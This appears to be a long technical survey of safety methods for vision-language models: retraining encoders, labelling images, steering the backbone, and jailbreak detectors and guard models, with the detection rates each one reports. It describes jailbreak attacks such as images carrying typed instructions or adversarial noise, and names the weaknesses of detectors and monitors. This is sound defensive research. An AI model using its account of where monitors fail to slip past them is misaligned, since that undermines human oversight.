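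Groups of inputs can overlap in a t-SNE plot even when the model retains the information that separates them. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's final output scores, which come after the layers where the groups overlap. These probes still identified 97–100% of the harmful inputs from one benchmark. The overlap may only reflect a change in which differences dominate the hidden states, rather than a loss of understanding.

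The probes did worse when the harmful inputs looked more like the harmless ones. On VLGuard, which contains both kinds, they identified only 59% of the harmful inputs for LLaVA-1.5 and 82–87% for the other two models. In a second test with harmful and harmless inputs of similar structure, LLaVA-1.5's probe had an accuracy of 90.3% but an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Coarse colours alone separate VLGuard's safe and unsafe cases almost perfectly, so even the better results may not reflect an understanding of harm.

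The supposed safety layers are also close to the layers that supposedly understand the input. For their own method, Wang and colleagues chose layer 15 as the layer of understanding in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and layer 13 as the nearest safety layer. In Qwen-VL, they chose layer 18 for understanding and layer 17 for safety. Some of the "early" safety heads are therefore in the middle of the network.

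### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in more than their conclusions:

| | SSU-Bench | Safety neurons | Early safety heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Situational | Harmful text or depicted harm | Mostly harmful requests with images |
| Model's task | Judge whether the input is safe | Respond to the request | Respond to the request |
| Measure | Probability of "Yes" | Refusals | Refusal phrases |
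| Inputs compared | Pairs that differ in one detail | Separate datasets | Separate datasets |

Much of the difference between finding one direction and finding many comes from the task. A model that must answer "Yes" or "No" has to reduce a red light, a cracked helmet and an allergen warning to the same choice, so a shared direction at the final token is not very surprising. When the model can respond freely, it may refuse, add a warning, or ignore the hazard and describe the picture, so it doesn't have to represent every hazard in the same way.

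The choice of inputs also matters. Subtracting one hidden state from the other in a minimal pair largely cancels out everything except the hazard. When harmful and safe pictures come from different collections, the directions that separate them can also reflect photographic style or subject. Researchers may need to remove fifty such directions simply because many of them are unrelated to harm.

The number of neurons that control an outcome can also differ from the number of directions that do. If a direction has equal weight on 4,096 numbers, each contributes only 1/4,096 of the signal, and silencing any one of them changes almost nothing. A search for single neurons would find none, although one direction controls the outcome. Finding zero image neurons in Gemma-4-31B is therefore compatible with finding a single verdict direction in Gemma-3-12B. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for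 Multimodal Safety* (2026) finds that refusal directions learned from text also work on images and videos, though unevenly across models and layers, which is some evidence for shared directions in refusal itself.

The two most detailed papers agree on layer 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both study. In one, removing directions reduced refusals of harmful images most at that layer, where a single direction accounted for most of the effect. The other, SSU-Bench, places the handoff to the final token at the same layer. The match could be a coincidence, since the most effective layer in Qwen3-VL-2B was layer 6.

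Early safety heads are also compatible with a late verdict, because an early head could help recognise a dangerous word long before the final token receives the verdict. Removing a head shows that later computation depends on it, while copying the final token shows when that token contains the result. The SSU-Bench researchers looked for important heads only in the layers around the handoff, so they could not have found early ones.

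Inside the model, judging a request unsafe may also be separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research on text models in which one direction represents whether a request is harmful and another controls refusal, so a model can answer a request it represents as harmful. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reports a similar separation for images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, directions that detect situational harm with an AUROC of up to 0.99 do not control refusal. A model could therefore carry information about the hazard through to the final token, judge the hazard correctly when asked, and still help with the dangerous request.

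Nobody has traced an ordinary refusal of a harmful picture with minimal pairs, so it is unknown whether depicted harm disappears at the same point as situational harm. The Security Tensors experiment found a weak response to harmful images, which would fit a loss between the image and the text, but it used a cross-attention model. Nobody has explained why visual refusals depend on so many directions in Qwen3-VL-2B, or why the final token takes over after about half the layers in Gemma-3 but only after 70% in Qwen2.5-VL. Running the verdict question and the normal request on the same pictures, in the same model, would at least separate the effect of the task from the effect of the harm.

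## Safety training of the encoder compared with safety training of the language model

A developer who wants a vision-language model to respond safely to harmful images can train the encoder, which changes the image features, or the language backbone, which changes how the model responds to those features. Encoder training affects every system that uses the encoder, whatever the user asks, while backbone training changes how the model responds to the image and the request together. The difference matters most when a user has a good reason to ask about something harmful, because the backbone can only warn about content that is still present in the image features.

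### Redirecting unsafe pictures

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP to ignore harmful content by training it to give an unsafe picture a vector similar to the one the original CLIP gives a harmless version of the same scene. "Unsafe" covers 20 categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and theft.

This training requires matched safe and unsafe pictures, which the researchers had to make. They started with 165,000 captioned photographs from COCO. A language model rewrote each caption to add something harmful, and an image generator made a picture from the new caption. Each training example therefore consists of a safe photograph, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe picture.

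Let E be the image encoder during training, E₀ a frozen copy of the original, x* an unsafe picture and x its safe partner. Two losses compare pictures with pictures:

redirection loss = −cos(E(x*), E₀(x))

preservation loss = −cos(E(x), E₀(x))

One loss falls as the encoder moves an unsafe picture towards the original position of its safe partner. A second loss keeps the safe picture where it was, so that systems built on the original CLIP can still use the retrained version. Two contrastive losses compare pictures with text. One trains the encoder to match an unsafe picture to its safe caption more closely than to the other captions in the batch, and the other does this for safe pictures. CLIP's text encoder goes through the same training with the roles of pictures and captions reversed.

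Poppi and colleagues then put the Safe-CLIP image encoder into a LLaVA model and asked for descriptions of real unsafe photographs. GPT-3.5 classified 62.6% of the descriptions of nude or pornographic pictures as unsafe with the original encoder, and 26.7% with Safe-CLIP. On pictures from SMID, the database of moral and immoral scenes used to build Q16, the share fell from 22.2% to 11.7%. The training losses act only on CLIP's final summary vector, but LLaVA's input is the patch vectors from one layer earlier, so the training must have changed those vectors too.

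Filtering harmful pictures out of the training data seems to do much less than Safe-CLIP's training. Poppi and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained from scratch on a filtered collection. Given a nude picture and a mix of safe and unsafe texts, it chose an unsafe text as the best match in 61.4% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the original CLIP and 28.8% for Safe-CLIP.

However, every safe picture in the training data is a photograph and every unsafe one comes from an image generator, so the encoder could learn to redirect any picture that looks generated. The results on real photographs show that it learned more than this. But for the photographs in SMID, the share matched with unsafe text fell only from 41.4% to 34.5%, so some of the effect on generated pictures may depend on their style.

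Harm may also remain readable after redirection, since a linear probe can sometimes separate vectors that are very similar overall. A monitor with its own probe might detect violence that is missing from the backbone's output. Training a probe on Safe-CLIP's output could settle whether harm remains readable, which retrieval tests and captions cannot do.

### Nearer targets and separate labels

Redirection can damage an encoder's ordinary abilities. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a retrained Safe-CLIP averaged 52.2% accuracy on 11 image classification benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for the original CLIP. The paper attributes much of this drop to poorly matched pairs of unsafe and safe examples. In one pair, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and the safe caption describes a cake next to fruit. The contrastive loss also pushes the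 unsafe image away from every other safe caption in the batch, including ones that would fit better.

SafeR-CLIP instead searches the dataset for the safe caption closest to the unsafe one, which in this case describes a child at a table with some food. It also replaces the contrastive redirection loss with a comparison between two captions:

loss = log(1 + exp(cos(picture, unsafe caption) − cos(picture, nearest safe caption)))

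This loss falls as the picture becomes more similar to the safe caption than to the unsafe one, which is the only caption treated as wrong. Training starts with pairs whose captions are already similar and adds harder pairs later.

These changes raised average accuracy to 60.2%, still 14.1 points below the original. Fine-tuning without redirection accounts for about half of that loss, since a CLIP model that Yousaf and colleagues fine-tuned only on the safe pairs reached 67.3%. Relative to that model, redirection lowered accuracy by 15.1 points in Safe-CLIP and 7.1 in SafeR-CLIP.

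Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, correct a different mistake. The earlier methods treat every generated picture as unsafe, but a caption about fraud may lead to a picture of an ordinary office. For a new set of 195,000 quadruplets, the researchers used automatic classifiers to label each generated caption and picture separately:

| | Harmless picture | Unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
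| Harmless caption | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Unsafe caption | 30.5% | 52.3% |

By these labels, 39.3% of the generated pictures are harmless, but Safe-CLIP's rule would redirect all of them. ShieldCLIP's training redirects only the pictures labelled unsafe. The encoder then has to treat some generated pictures as safe, which also makes picture style a less reliable shortcut for judging safety.

The image labels come from Q16, which often misses hateful pictures, and the nudity detector NudeNet. In a check of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 81% of the image labels. A hateful picture that both classifiers miss is labeled harmless, so the training preserves its features.

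The ShieldCLIP paper compares all three methods in the same LLaVA model, using 1,000 real unsafe pictures from each of three sources. The last column is the average accuracy on six ordinary classification benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Encoder | Unsafe captions, NudeNet pictures | Unsafe captions, pornographic web pictures | Unsafe captions, SMID | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
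| CLIP | 58.6% | 32.4% | 8.8% | 80.2% |
| Safe-CLIP | 14.6% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 73.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 17.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% | 77.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 12.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 78.6% |

ShieldCLIP keeps most of CLIP's ordinary accuracy and does best on nudity and pornography. On SMID, which covers a wider range of harm, the three methods produced between 22 and 25 unsafe captions per 1,000 pictures, so the newer methods did not visibly improve safety there.

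Retrieval results depend heavily on the test. In their own evaluation, Yousaf and colleagues found that SafeR-CLIP matched 10.7% of NudeNet pictures with unsafe text, compared with 94.1% for the original CLIP. The ShieldCLIP paper reports 70.3% for SafeR-CLIP, which is worse than the 65.6% it reports for the original CLIP. Because the original CLIP's scores differ so much between the tests, the two sets of figures are not comparable.

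Some of ShieldCLIP's advantage comes from its new data. When Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP on the new quadruplets, it matched 15.2% of unsafe pictures from the new test set with unsafe text, compared with 20.8% for ShieldCLIP. But on the older test set, the rates were 59.9% for Safe-CLIP and 22.6% for ShieldCLIP. The separate labels and the losses built on them seem to help most with pictures from a different source.

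### What redirection removes

A model with a redirected encoder may be unable to describe, report or warn about violence, because the backbone receives features that resemble those of a harmless scene. The ShieldCLIP paper compares LLaVA's descriptions of a photograph of a sink filled with red liquid. The original model mentions blood and suggests that someone is injured. With Safe-CLIP, the model describes a dirty sink with murky water, and with ShieldCLIP, a sink of water with a spoon floating in it. If the liquid is blood, both safety-trained encoders have kept the model from reporting an emergency.

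The main safety measure can reward this failure because it counts how many captions a classifier finds unsafe. A caption that falsely describes an injury as a harmless sink scores better than one that describes the injury explicitly. In other examples from the paper, the captions falsely describe a sexual object as a banana or a hot dog.

For situational harm, redirection can remove the detail that makes a request dangerous. For example, a parent might upload a photograph of a child at a table with a gun on it and ask whether the child can play there. SafeR-CLIP's training moves the encoding of such a picture towards that of a child with some food. This makes the patch vectors of the two pictures more similar but not identical, so it is harder for the backbone to warn the parent, though it may still be able to. If the vectors were identical, the backbone would have to give the same answer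 to both pictures, however it was trained.

Classification benchmarks are a poor measure of how much an encoder's knowledge of harmful concepts is lost in safety training, because they mostly contain ordinary objects, food and scenes. But the 11 benchmarks in the SafeR-CLIP paper include ImageNet, which has a "revolver" class. Comparing the encoder's accuracy on that class before and after training would show how much of the concept it has lost.

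Poppi and colleagues defend encoder training in the ShieldCLIP paper by arguing that one repaired encoder makes many systems safer, and their results for image generators support this. When they replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the one from ShieldCLIP, the share of harmful pictures fell from 38.1% to 3.5% on one set of web prompts. An image generator or a public image search rarely needs to report violence, so losing the concept matters little there. A company could also keep the original encoder for its content moderators.

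The reply is less convincing for vision-language models. ShieldCLIP's image encoder can replace a model's existing encoder without retraining only if the model was built on the same version of CLIP. The researchers therefore chose a LLaVA model built on that version instead of one with the usual LLaVA encoder, which takes larger images. For a model such as Qwen3-VL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the backbone, safety training would have to start from the model's own encoder.

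HySAC is a compromise between keeping and erasing harmful concepts. According to the ShieldCLIP paper, it arranges safe and unsafe content in separate regions of a hierarchy, so a search can move from an unsafe region to a safe one. But HySAC uses hyperbolic geometry, and Yousaf and colleagues note that hyperbolic encoders do not currently work with downstream systems built for CLIP.

### Keeping the concept and labelling it

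A developer can pass a harmful image to the language model with a warning instead of hiding it. *PSA-VLM* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) does this with LLaVA-1.5. It keeps the image encoder and its ordinary projector, and adds a second projector that extracts safety-related features. A small classifier, the safety head, combines these features with the request to predict one of six types of risk and one of three levels. The method also adds learned vectors, called safety tokens, alongside the image.

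When the model runs, the software adds safety instructions to the prompt based on the predicted type and level. The language model therefore receives the warning partly as text, the form in which it originally learned to refuse. It also receives the image's ordinary features, so it can still describe the scene if the operator allows that.

In the first training stage, the researchers train only the new parts, which takes about an hour on four processors. The second stage also trains the backbone. GPT-4V scored the answers to harmful pictures, with higher scores for safer answers:

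| 7-billion-parameter model | Politics | Pornography | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.00 | 1.19 | 5.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard | 7.58 | 6.83 | 7.33 |
| PSA-VLM, backbone frozen | 9.00 | 7.49 | 6.43 |
| PSA-VLM, backbone trained | 8.91 | 6.82 | 7.20 |

The score for pornography rises from 1.19 to 7.49 without any change to the encoder or the backbone, so the frozen features must contain enough information to recognise many of these pictures. Most of the improvement comes from the safety head. In a separate comparison with a trained backbone, the score was 1.51 without the new modules, 1.61 with only the safety tokens and 7.64 with only the safety head.

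Ordinary fine-tuning on VLGuard's examples, with no added modules (second row of the table), does about as well as the full PSA-VLM on pornography and slightly better on cyberbullying. PSA-VLM is clearly better only on political content. It may also benefit from training pictures that resemble the test pictures more closely than VLGuard's do.

*Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the safety head correctly identified the type of risk for 99% of pornographic pictures and 86% of cyberbullying pictures. The pictures came from several separate collections, so without a test on new sources, it is unclear how much the head relies on the style of each collection rather than recognising harm in general.

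Labels let an operator apply different rules to the same picture. Liu and colleagues give the example of explicit content that a service may describe to adults in some countries but must withhold from minors. An encoder that has removed the content cannot support both rules. If the encoder wrongly redirects a picture, the model gives a false description, which the user may not notice. A wrong label usually leads instead to a refusal or an unnecessary warning, which the user can question. PSA-VLM, for example, refused to answer questions about some harmless pictures.

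### Why unfamiliar layers weaken refusals

Bachu and colleagues found that refusals weaken in three vision-language models when the language model receives features from encoder layers it was not trained on. They conclude that harmful information is unevenly distributed across the encoder. To restore refusals, they trained the language model of LLaVA-1.5 with reinforcement learning on features from an intermediate encoder layer, keeping the encoder and projector frozen. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers.

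One of their test sets combines ten harmful requests with ten harmless pictures. The table gives averages for each third of the encoder, along with the accuracy on ordinary questions about images:

| Encoder layers | Harmful answers, before | After | Ordinary accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.38% | 45.15% | 24.80% | 24.85% |
| 9–16 | 70.00% | 47.50% | 47.25% | 46.52% |
| 17–24 | 48.50% | 21.25% | 74.14% | 73.32% |

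The test pictures show things like a television, a sunflower and a city skyline, so they contain no harmful visual content that could be unevenly distributed. The accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the backbone cannot interpret the vectors it receives. With features from the first eight layers, the model answers only a quarter of ordinary questions correctly. Bachu and colleagues describe the intermediate features as unlike those used in training. A blank image also greatly weakened LLaVA-1.5's refusals in the experiment described earlier, so an image doesn't need harmful content to have this effect.

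The share of harmful answers does not simply follow how unfamiliar the features are, though. Between the first and the middle third of the layers, ordinary accuracy nearly doubles, while harmful answers fall by only five points. On a second test set, the rates of harmful answers before training were almost the same in all three thirds (53.79%, 49.33% and 48.62%). The last third also includes the layer that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses, so its average does not cover only unfamiliar layers.

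Even the ranking of the layers depends on which model evaluates the answers. Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, flagged the most answers as unsafe with early layers, but the reward model gave answers from those layers the highest scores. Llama Guard can flag an answer that merely agrees to help, while the reward model penalises such an answer less than one with usable details. Poorly understood images might lead to more answers that merely agree to help.

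Retraining the projector could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train a new projector on ordinary captions, using features from a middle encoder layer, until the model could answer questions about images well. If refusals then returned to their usual level, unfamiliar features would be the likely cause of the weak refusals, but if refusals stayed weak, something else about the layer must matter.

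Layer-wise training made the backbone refuse more often at every depth while leaving ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. On the second test set, the rate of harmful answers with late layers fell from 48.62% to 3.53%. The benefit was smaller on a third set, where the rate with early layers fell only from 83.33% to 67.89%. These results all concern harmful requests, so they don't show whether such training would help a model respond to a photograph of violence.

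### Correcting the backbone while it runs

A developer can also change the backbone's hidden states without any training. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, call their version of this approach CARE. They compare hidden states from successful attacks with those from ordinary inputs and look for directions u that satisfy

C(attack) u = λ C(ordinary) u

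where each C is a covariance matrix, which describes how the states vary. The number λ is the variance along u among attacks divided by the variance among ordinary inputs. A direction with λ = 10 therefore varies ten times as much among attacks. CARE removes the directions with the largest λ from the output of selected layers and partly replaces them with values from ordinary inputs. It computes separate directions for visual tokens and text tokens.

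On one benchmark of attacks, the success rate against Qwen2.5-VL fell from 36.29% to 8.72%. Fu and colleagues also applied the correction at different depths:

| Attack success after correction | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.1% | 11.5% | 13.8% |

Correcting the middle layers worked best in both models, but by only 2.1 and 0.6 points over the next-best group. The Qwen margin is too small to support Fu and colleagues' claim that this confirms they have found the layers responsible for safety, and in both models corrections at any depth had fairly similar success rates. The ranking is consistent with the experiments on situational harm, in which information about a hazard passes from the image to the text in the middle of the backbone.

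The directions for visual tokens matter most when the attack comes through the image. Against images with adversarial noise, CARE reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 61.11% to 4.60%. The rate was 46.13% without the visual directions and 15.51% without the text directions. This is further evidence that text-derived directions cannot fully replace image-derived ones.

The attack examples used to find the visual directions include images with adversarial noise or typed instructions, while the ordinary examples are COCO photographs. CARE may therefore detect noise or printed text instead of harmful content. It is a promising defence against such attacks, but its results don't show how it would handle an unaltered photograph of an assault. CARE's correction also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.73 points on a difficult test of general visual ability.

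### Which method suits which harm

| Kind of harm | Redirecting in the encoder | Labelling the picture | Training or correcting the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depicted | Suppresses explicit descriptions, but also accurate warnings | Keeps the content and flags it | Can refuse or warn if the content affects its answer |
| Written inside the image | Would have to hide what the text means | Can flag it if the encoder has read the words | Can respond to words that it can read from the visual tokens |
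| Situational | Cannot take the request into account and may hide the hazard | Can pass on hazards covered by its labels | Can combine the hazard with the request |
| Harmful request with a harmless picture | No direct effect | Possible only if the label also depends on the request | Acts directly on the response |

For depicted harm, the right choice depends on what the system is for. Redirection suits an image generator or a search engine for children, because neither has to explain what it leaves out. An assistant for content moderators or blind users has to describe violent pictures accurately, so its encoder must preserve their content. Labels can then determine how much detail each user gets.

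Redirection works poorly for harmful text inside an image. Someone who receives a death threat may upload a screenshot and ask how to report it, and an encoder that turned the threat into a harmless note would make the answer useless. Training an encoder can also make harmful content easier to read, as it did for the camouflaged words described earlier, but the language model still has to respond safely once it can read the words.

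Situational harm calls for changes to the backbone, since the encoder processes the image without the request. A redirected encoder would have to hide all kitchen knives to prevent every dangerous use of one. Labels help only with hazards their designers anticipated, which would probably not include a cracked helmet or a red traffic light. Increasing the text's attention to the relevant part of the image, as in the SSU-Bench experiment, preserves the information about the hazard and helps the backbone connect it with the request.

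Defending against a harmful request paired with a harmless picture also requires work on the language model, or on the gap between image and text vectors at the projector, because the model might still comply even if the encoder represented the picture perfectly.

The published studies use different models, pictures and judges, so their results cannot be used to rank these methods directly. A fair comparison would apply each method to the same model and test the resulting models on matched pictures with three requests: describe the scene, say whether anyone is in danger, and help with something harmful. Scoring only refusals would favour a model that no longer recognises blood. The second request would expose that failure, because the model should warn about an injured person but say that nobody is hurt when the picture shows spilled paint.

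## Filters and monitors placed at different depths

A developer can also leave the vision-language model unchanged and add a detector that blocks harmful inputs or sends them for review. The detector can read the raw image, the encoder's output, the visual tokens in the language backbone or the last token of the prompt. This choice determines whether the detector can account for the user's request, how much computation it adds and which mistakes it is likely to make.

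### What a detector can see at each point

| Reading point | What can influence the score | Extra computation | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | The picture | From simple statistics to a separate encoder | Reacts to tampering or style instead of harm |
| Encoder's output | The picture | Less than a millisecond | Misses harm that its categories describe poorly |
| Visual tokens in the backbone | The picture and any text before it | Less than a millisecond | Learns the source of the training pictures |
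| Last token of the prompt | The picture and the request | Little, but only after the model has processed the whole prompt | Reacts to the wording, or repeats the model's own mistakes |

When the image comes before the request, the request cannot change anything listed before the last row of the table. Suppose 1,000 users upload photographs of spoiled food, and 100 of them ask how to serve it. The others want a description or ask whether to throw it away. A perfect detector for spoiled food flags all 1,000 inputs, so only 10% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold doesn't raise that share if both groups upload similar pictures, because it drops dangerous and harmless requests in roughly the same proportion.

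### Screening the picture before the model receives it

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, use a separate run of CLIP to find unsafe regions. They divide the picture into patches, encode each one, and compare it with several phrasings of each unsafe category. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of weighted points to another:

cost = min Σ T(m,n) · (1 − cos(x(m), z(n)))

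Here x(m) is the vector of patch m, z(n) is the vector of phrase n, and T(m,n) is the weight the matching moves between them. The software treats patches with a low cost as unsafe and blacks them out. It also adds a safety reminder to the prompt and strengthens the backbone's attention to that reminder.

On SPA-VL, a benchmark of harmful questions about images, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of unsafe answers from 46.04% to 10.31%. The reminder and the attention change alone lowered it to 32.12%, so blacking out patches lowered it by about another 22 points. The test took 42 minutes instead of 37. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions rose slightly, from 78.51% to 79.21%, which suggests that the software rarely hides the parts of an image needed to answer them.

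These figures measure the model's answers, not the patch detector's accuracy. Blacking out patches, like redirecting pictures in the encoder, can keep the model from warning about an injury.

Simple statistics of the raw image detect something different. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, look for pictures that someone has altered to manipulate a model. One of their measures compares the energy in fine detail with the energy in coarse structure:

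ratio = E(high frequencies) / E(low frequencies)

The software combines checks for image manipulation with a test inside the encoder. It hides random parts of the picture, records how the encoder's vectors change, and compares this change with the average for a few known malicious images. An unaltered photograph of an assault should pass both kinds of test, since they look for manipulation. Strong image compression could also cause false alarms because it removes fine detail.

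### Reusing the encoder's summary token

LLaVA-1.5 computes CLIP's summary token for every image and then discards it. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this token to filter toxic images without any training. The method, SafeCLIP, leaves the encoder unchanged, unlike the retrained Safe-CLIP described earlier.

SafeCLIP projects the token into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. It compares the result with five descriptions for each of eight categories: neutral, pornography, blood, guns, knives, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes. Cosine similarities s become probabilities through

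p(c) = exp(100 · s(c)) / Σ exp(100 · s(c′))

where the sum covers all eight categories. Because of the factor of 100, a lead of only 0.01 in similarity multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The method averages the probabilities over the five descriptions and flags the picture if any harmful category exceeds 0.6. The software then adds an instruction telling the model to check the image for harmful content and refuse if it finds any.

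With this filter, LLaVA-1.5 refused to describe about 67% of the harmful pictures, compared with at most 3.2% in any category without it. The false alarm rate on neutral pictures was 3.2%. The check took about 0.35 milliseconds, while the model needed 69 milliseconds to produce its first word. The table gives results for some of the categories in per cent, along with those of a small classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same token:

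| Content | Classified correctly by SafeCLIP | Classified correctly by trained classifier | Refused by LLaVA-1.5 with SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 98.6 | 96.7 | 87.2 |
| Blood | 76.9 | 98.2 | 67.9 |
| Guns | 77.2 | 82.3 | 65.5 |
| Knives | 68.6 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Alcohol | 97.9 | 87.7 | 55.5 |

The trained classifier recognised far more of the bloody pictures, so the token contains information about blood that the five descriptions miss. Some of this advantage may come from the style of the picture collections. Both methods do worst on knives, which Zhao and colleagues note also appear in harmless scenes, such as a man cooking dinner.

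A correct detection does not guarantee a refusal. SafeCLIP classified nearly all the alcohol pictures correctly, but LLaVA refused only 55.5% of them. Some probably stayed below the 0.6 threshold. For the rest, the added instruction still left the refusal to LLaVA, which may not classify a glass of wine as harmful. A filter that blocked flagged pictures itself would avoid this second decision, but all its false alarms would become refusals.

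The method also requires an encoder that still matches CLIP's text encoder, so it would not transfer directly to a model with a retrained encoder, such as Qwen3-VL.

### A probe on the visual tokens

Zhang and colleagues placed a linear probe on the average of the visual tokens' hidden states inside the backbone. The model computes these states anyway, so the probe only has to read them. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe took 0.234 milliseconds per request and added 0.36% to prompt processing time. When the image comes first in the prompt, the system can store the score and reuse it for every later question about that image.

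They compared this probe with a safety pass, which runs the model a second time with a safety policy in the prompt and trains a probe on the resulting hidden states. This took 95.82 milliseconds, or 45.27 when the system reused stored computations for the image. The researchers set each threshold so that it flagged 5% of the harmless inputs in a calibration set, then tested both detectors on new photographs:

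| Model and benchmark | Harmful inputs detected by the cheap probe | Detected by the safety pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 29.9% | 55.8% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 34.9% | 10.1% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 40.3% | 26.0% |

The detector that needs more compute was better on the larger model and worse on the smaller one. The probe that needs less compute detected 29.9% of harmful inputs on MSSBench despite an AUROC of 0.899, so a detector can rank inputs well on average and still miss most harmful ones at a low false alarm rate. The same probe seemed to detect 88.0% when the training and test photographs overlapped, as described earlier.

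### Detectors at the end of the prompt

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, search the last token of the prompt for signs that the model is close to refusing. They collect words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and build a vector r with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. At each layer, they use the model's own output table U to convert the last token's hidden state h(ℓ) into a score for every word, and compute

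F(ℓ) = cos(U h(ℓ), r)

A few safe and unsafe examples show in which layers F differs most between the two groups. The detector adds up F over these layers and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

The method aims to detect jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. On LLaVA-1.6, its AUROC was 0.997 for images containing typed harmful instructions and 0.846 for MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of harmful requests with images. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the figures were 0.910 and 0.764. The harmless inputs in all these tests came from MM-Vet, a collection of ordinary visual questions, so part of the score may reflect the type of task. The method may also work poorly on depicted harm. Xu and colleagues found that photographs of guns or blood rarely made models refuse, so F may hardly respond to them.

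Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, train a detector without showing it any jailbreaks. They fit a linear classifier to the last token at every layer, using 100 safe and 100 openly harmful inputs, and keep the layers where it is at least 90% accurate. This gives each input a list S of probabilities, one per layer. A small network called an autoencoder then learns to compress and reconstruct these lists, using only safe inputs. The detector's score is the reconstruction error

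error = ‖S′ − S‖²

where S′ is the reconstructed list. A jailbreak may leave a pattern across the layers that safe inputs do not produce, and the autoencoder reconstructs such a pattern poorly.

Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.984 on three models. HiddenDetect averaged between 0.775 and 0.829 in the same tests. On one kind of jailbreak against LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.327, so it usually ranked the attacks below the harmless inputs.

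Liang and colleagues also tested a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs. At that threshold, their detector caught 49% to 76% of attacks on average, depending on the model, but it caught none of a type called MML, even though its AUROC for MML on LLaVA was 0.9645. This can happen if 3.55% of the harmless inputs score higher than every attack and the rest score lower. The AUROC is then exactly 0.9645, but any threshold that catches an attack also flags at least 3.55% of the harmless inputs. The 1% threshold is also uncertain because it comes from about 100 harmless inputs, so a single unusual one can determine it.

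The layer classifiers were over 90% accurate as early as layer 4. Liang and colleagues suggest that visual information lets classifiers distinguish safe inputs from harmful ones at earlier layers. But their harmful inputs were instructions and their safe ones were questions about pictures, so the wording alone may explain the result. Testing the classifiers with grey canvases instead of pictures would help show whether the visual information contributes.

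According to Zhang and colleagues, there are no published results for either of these detectors on safe and harmful requests about the same photograph. How well they detect situational harm is therefore unknown.

### Guard models that accept images

A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Guard models for images process the raw image with their own encoder and backbone, which takes extra compute. Many also receive the request, so they can in principle judge situational harm.

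In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared current guard models under the same conditions and trained their own on 1.5 million examples. The table shows F1 scores in per cent. The middle column gives scores on the LLaVAGuard test set, where models judge only whether a picture is unsafe, and the last column averages scores over seven tests of pictures, requests and answers.

| Guard model | Pictures alone | Average of seven tests |
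|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 18.3 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) | 43.0 | 69.8 |
| LLaVAShield (7B) | 58.6 | 68.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| SafeAtlas Guard (8B) | 71.7 | 79.7 |

A guard model built for conversations can therefore be a poor image filter. SafeAtlas Guard scored 95.4 for requests on a new benchmark from the same project, but this score is less informative because three older guard models produced the request labels, and SafeAtlas Guard learned from labels produced the same way. In a check of 600 examples, the benchmark's five-level labels exactly matched people's judgements in only 52.5% of cases.

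Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, built a smaller guard model with 3 billion parameters. The operator writes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the model's scores for "yes" and "no" give the result. A hospital and a school can therefore apply different rules to the same picture. The model's average F1 on three image benchmarks was 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next-best model.

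Shieldstral receives everything needed to judge situational harm. However, its training data label a picture and text together as unsafe only if at least one of them is unsafe alone. A photograph of spoiled food with a question about serving it therefore counts as safe, and training on such labels leads the model to ignore situational harm.

A guard model's hidden states may contain information about harm that its verdict doesn't reflect. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, studied text-only records of AI agents using software tools. Each matched pair had identical agent messages and final actions, and differed only in the tool's description. Three guard models' verdicts did no better than chance at ranking the unsafe case higher. A direction in the models' hidden states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and worked best in the middle layers. Situational harm also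 depends on context, so the middle layers of image guard models would be worth testing in the same way.

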